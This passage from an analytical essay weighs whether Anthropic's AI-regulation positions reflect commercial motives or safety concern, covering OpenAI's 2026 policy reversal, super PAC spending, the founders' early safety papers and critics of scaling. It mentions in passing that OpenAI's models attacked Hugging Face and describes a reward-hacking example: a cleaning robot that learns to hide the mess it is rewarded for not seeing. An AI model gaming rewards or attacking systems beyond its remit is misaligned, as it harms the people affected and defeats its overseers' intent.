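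Anthropic's opposition to the bill is evidence against a simple commercial motive, since the bill would have lowered its legal risk with no obvious downside. The bill would have lowered OpenAI's risk equally, so opposing it gave Anthropic no advantage over its main rival. The evidence is weakened by how little Anthropic gave up by opposing the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic could expect some goodwill for standing apart from OpenAI.

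### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

OpenAI had long asked for a single federal framework that would override state rules, and it lobbied to weaken the EU's code of practice before agreeing to sign it, according to PYMNTS. In August 2025 it tried a different approach in California. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so the proposal would have left it with almost no new work. It would also have exempted small developers from duties that large ones could bear more easily.

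OpenAI's requests then became stricter within a few months:

- In May 2026 it endorsed Illinois's SB 315, including the compulsory audits, in OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility*. Anthropic says it was the first AI laboratory to support that bill.
- In August it asked California to add to SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger security requirements.
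- In September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety rules and endorsed four more California bills.
- Six days later OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that this was its first endorsement of a federal audit requirement.

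Other companies also moved toward Anthropic's positions, with Meta the main exception. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic in publicly addressing the dangers of frontier models. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) lists Amodei, Altman and Musk among the executives who wanted more government oversight, and President Trump as the leading opponent. Amodei had already written in June that he was encouraged to see other companies "come around" to Anthropic's positions.

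OpenAI now faces the accusation that Sacks makes against Anthropic. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that monitoring rules could create a "moat" around established developers if they eventually applied to smaller ones, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large companies could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

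Kimura's argument is stronger against OpenAI's request than against the transparency laws Anthropic supported. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so a law requiring it would raise rivals' costs more than OpenAI's.

Commercial interest in keeping out smaller rivals doesn't explain the timing, however. OpenAI was already one of the world's largest AI developers in 2024 and 2025, so that interest would have given it good reason to support SB 1047 and SB 53. By the time it changed its position, its models had attacked Hugging Face, and its newest model, Astra, had reached the level that OpenAI's own rules treat as a serious cybersecurity danger. Lehane attributes the change on some of the bills to "the recent jump in capabilities". That explanation is consistent with concern about danger, but also with a wish to repair OpenAI's reputation after the attack. State laws had also passed by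 then, and a company that must comply with several of them has reason to want a common standard.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife are among the other large donors. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main opponent is Public First, which Anthropic supports.

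Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation.

Three months after that primary, OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported. Brockman gave his money as an individual, and a company can disagree with its president. But a legislator trying to work out what OpenAI wanted would have seen the company claim support for a law after one of its leaders had financed a campaign against the law's author.

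*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections. Such a donation can still free up other donors' money for campaigns by funding the nonprofit's other work.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups connected to the industry before the midterms. It treats donors to both networks as one industry buying influence over its own regulation. That is a reasonable objection to how American campaigns raise money, but the two networks spent much of their money against each other. Grouping the donors together obscures this disagreement, which matters for the capture thesis.

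The spending also doesn't seem to have worked well. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its largest outlay in a competitive general election race, and the candidate lost. According to Stan, Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### How much a comparison of eight companies can prove

Of the eight companies in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI depend most on selling closed models, and they are the only two known to have supported all three state laws. If two of the eight were picked at random, the chance of getting this pair would be 1 in 28. That looks like good evidence that business models determine companies' positions.

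OpenAI and Anthropic share much more than a business model. OpenAI's founders also set out to build advanced AI safely, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and both companies employ many people who worry about catastrophe. There are too few firms to separate the effect of selling closed models from the effect of employing such people. The pattern is also recent. In September 2025, when Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI had lobbied against it, the same comparison would have suggested that business models explained very little.

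Public positions are also an imperfect guide to what companies want. OpenAI published its endorsements, whereas Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak. If OpenAI's private proposals also leaked, the two companies might look more similar or more different.

### What the founders wrote before Anthropic existed

Anthropic's founders warned about AI years before they started the company. In 2016 Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the best-known early papers in the field. They discussed accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and so learns to cover the mess up or stop looking. They thought researchers could study such problems without assuming superintelligent machines.

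Two years later Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* with 24 others. The report covered how criminals and governments might misuse the technology. It suggested that researchers consider assessing some work for risks before publishing it. It also suggested exploring arrangements in which a central provider lets others use a system without releasing it.

That second suggestion resembles Anthropic's present business and its worries about open weights. Amodei and Clark made it three years before Anthropic existed, which is strong evidence that they did not invent the concern to defend Claude's sales. Both worked at OpenAI at the time, so they were not disinterested, but OpenAI had no language model to sell in 2018.

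A match between a company's interests and its policies proves little about its motives, because people who think it dangerous to publish powerful models will tend to start companies that don't publish them, and those companies then profit from rules against publishing. In such cases the belief comes first and leads to the commercial interest. A critic can reply that the interest may since have made the belief harder to give up. An early paper can show that a belief was sincere at the time, but not how carefully the people who held it have re-examined it now that billions of dollars depend on it.

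The early papers are less helpful for explaining Anthropic's positions on domestic regulation. Neither paper proposed a testing agency, a threshold for training compute or a power to block releases, so later events have to explain Anthropic's specific demands.

### From SB 1047 to compulsory testing

Anthropic wrote two public letters about SB 1047, the California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. In July 2024, it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. It wanted the state to rely mainly on penalties after a disaster instead of enforcing rules beforehand, and it opposed a new state agency for frontier models. Legislators made several of these changes. In August, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain.

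In the same week, OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) opposed the bill outright and supported federal regulation. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Amodei has since explained his mixed feelings by pointing to Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. He wrote that requirements fixed in advance can take up 95% of the compliance work and turn out to matter very little. A company can correct a voluntary policy much more easily than legislators can correct a law. This is a serious argument for caution, but it was also convenient for Anthropic, which was then much smaller than OpenAI and Google and would have found detailed rules more of a burden.

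Anthropic's later requests mostly became stricter:

| Date | What Anthropic wanted | Evidence of danger at the time | Revenue run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August 2024 | Less enforcement before harm in SB 1047, then cautious approval | Mostly predictions | Below $1 billion |
| September 2025 | SB 53's disclosure duties | Stress tests and, that month, a state-backed attack using Claude Code | $7 billion in October |
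| June 2026 | Compulsory testing and a power to block releases | Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws | $65 billion by July |
| October 2026 | A draft bill with a much weaker blocking power | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | $81 billion |

Anthropic's policy requests became stricter between 2024 and June 2026. The danger from AI and the company's revenue both rose over that period, so either or both could explain the change.

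The October draft doesn't fit this pattern, because Anthropic asked for less even though the danger and the revenue had both grown since June. Its fear of a hostile administration, its wish to get something through Congress and its desire to protect its own products explain the draft better than either trend.

OpenAI's history gives a little evidence about Anthropic's motives before October. OpenAI also moved from resisting state laws to requesting mandatory rules, within months of Anthropic's June proposal. It was already large when it opposed SB 1047, so becoming large can't explain the change. Both companies faced the same rapid growth in what models could do and the same growth in public alarm, which suggests that danger, or the public's reaction to it, influenced Anthropic as well. But OpenAI may also have followed Anthropic's lead, in which case its change is little evidence of what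 moved Anthropic.

### Criticism from the AI safety community

Some people who share Anthropic's fears about AI think its founders have repeatedly found reasons to build faster. They begin with the founders' time at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He wanted OpenAI to build the model quickly but delay its release. OpenAI was selling access to it by mid-2020.

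Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders helped write a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with more computing power, data and parameters. The paper gave competitors a good reason to build larger models too.

People at OpenAI justified this work in several ways, all of which critics dispute. One argument was that other companies would soon build such models anyway. Hao concludes that Google and Chinese companies spent heavily on them only after ChatGPT appeared, so OpenAI may have started the race it expected. People at OpenAI also argued that a careful developer in the lead would have time to make its models safe before releasing them, but OpenAI's papers and products helped others catch up.

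The last argument was that building larger models early would make progress smoother by avoiding what researchers call a hardware overhang. If AI developers held back while chips kept improving, someone could later use all the unused computing power at once and produce a sudden, dangerous jump in capability. Critics reply that large models also increase demand for chips, so manufacturers make more of them.

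Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later became a trustee of Anthropic, has defended this last argument. He thought the overhang effect had been real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the extra safety work researchers would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. Nobody can test that guess, because it depends on how AI would have developed without OpenAI.

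Anthropic defends itself by arguing that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and that less cautious developers would lead if cautious ones stepped aside. It can cite the first version of Claude as one example of restraint. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by waiting, Anthropic may have lost the chance to lead the consumer market.

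Critics answer that the restraint didn't last. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. A month later, a leaked investor pitch described a plan to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best available at the time. When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the name implied developers should keep scaling by default.

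This record is some of the better evidence for motivated reasoning. But the founders' arguments are not independent, because someone who sincerely believed that powerful AI was coming soon, whoever built it, would probably accept all of them. The founders also accepted them at OpenAI, before they had their own company, although fast progress would have helped their careers and ambitions then too.

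Sacks and the safety critics both believe that Anthropic's reasoning serves its business, but Sacks expects the company to ask for too much regulation, while the safety critics expect it to ask for too little. Anthropic's 2024 request to weaken SB 1047 and its October 2026 draft fit the safety critics' prediction better, while its June 2026 call for compulsory testing fits Sacks's.
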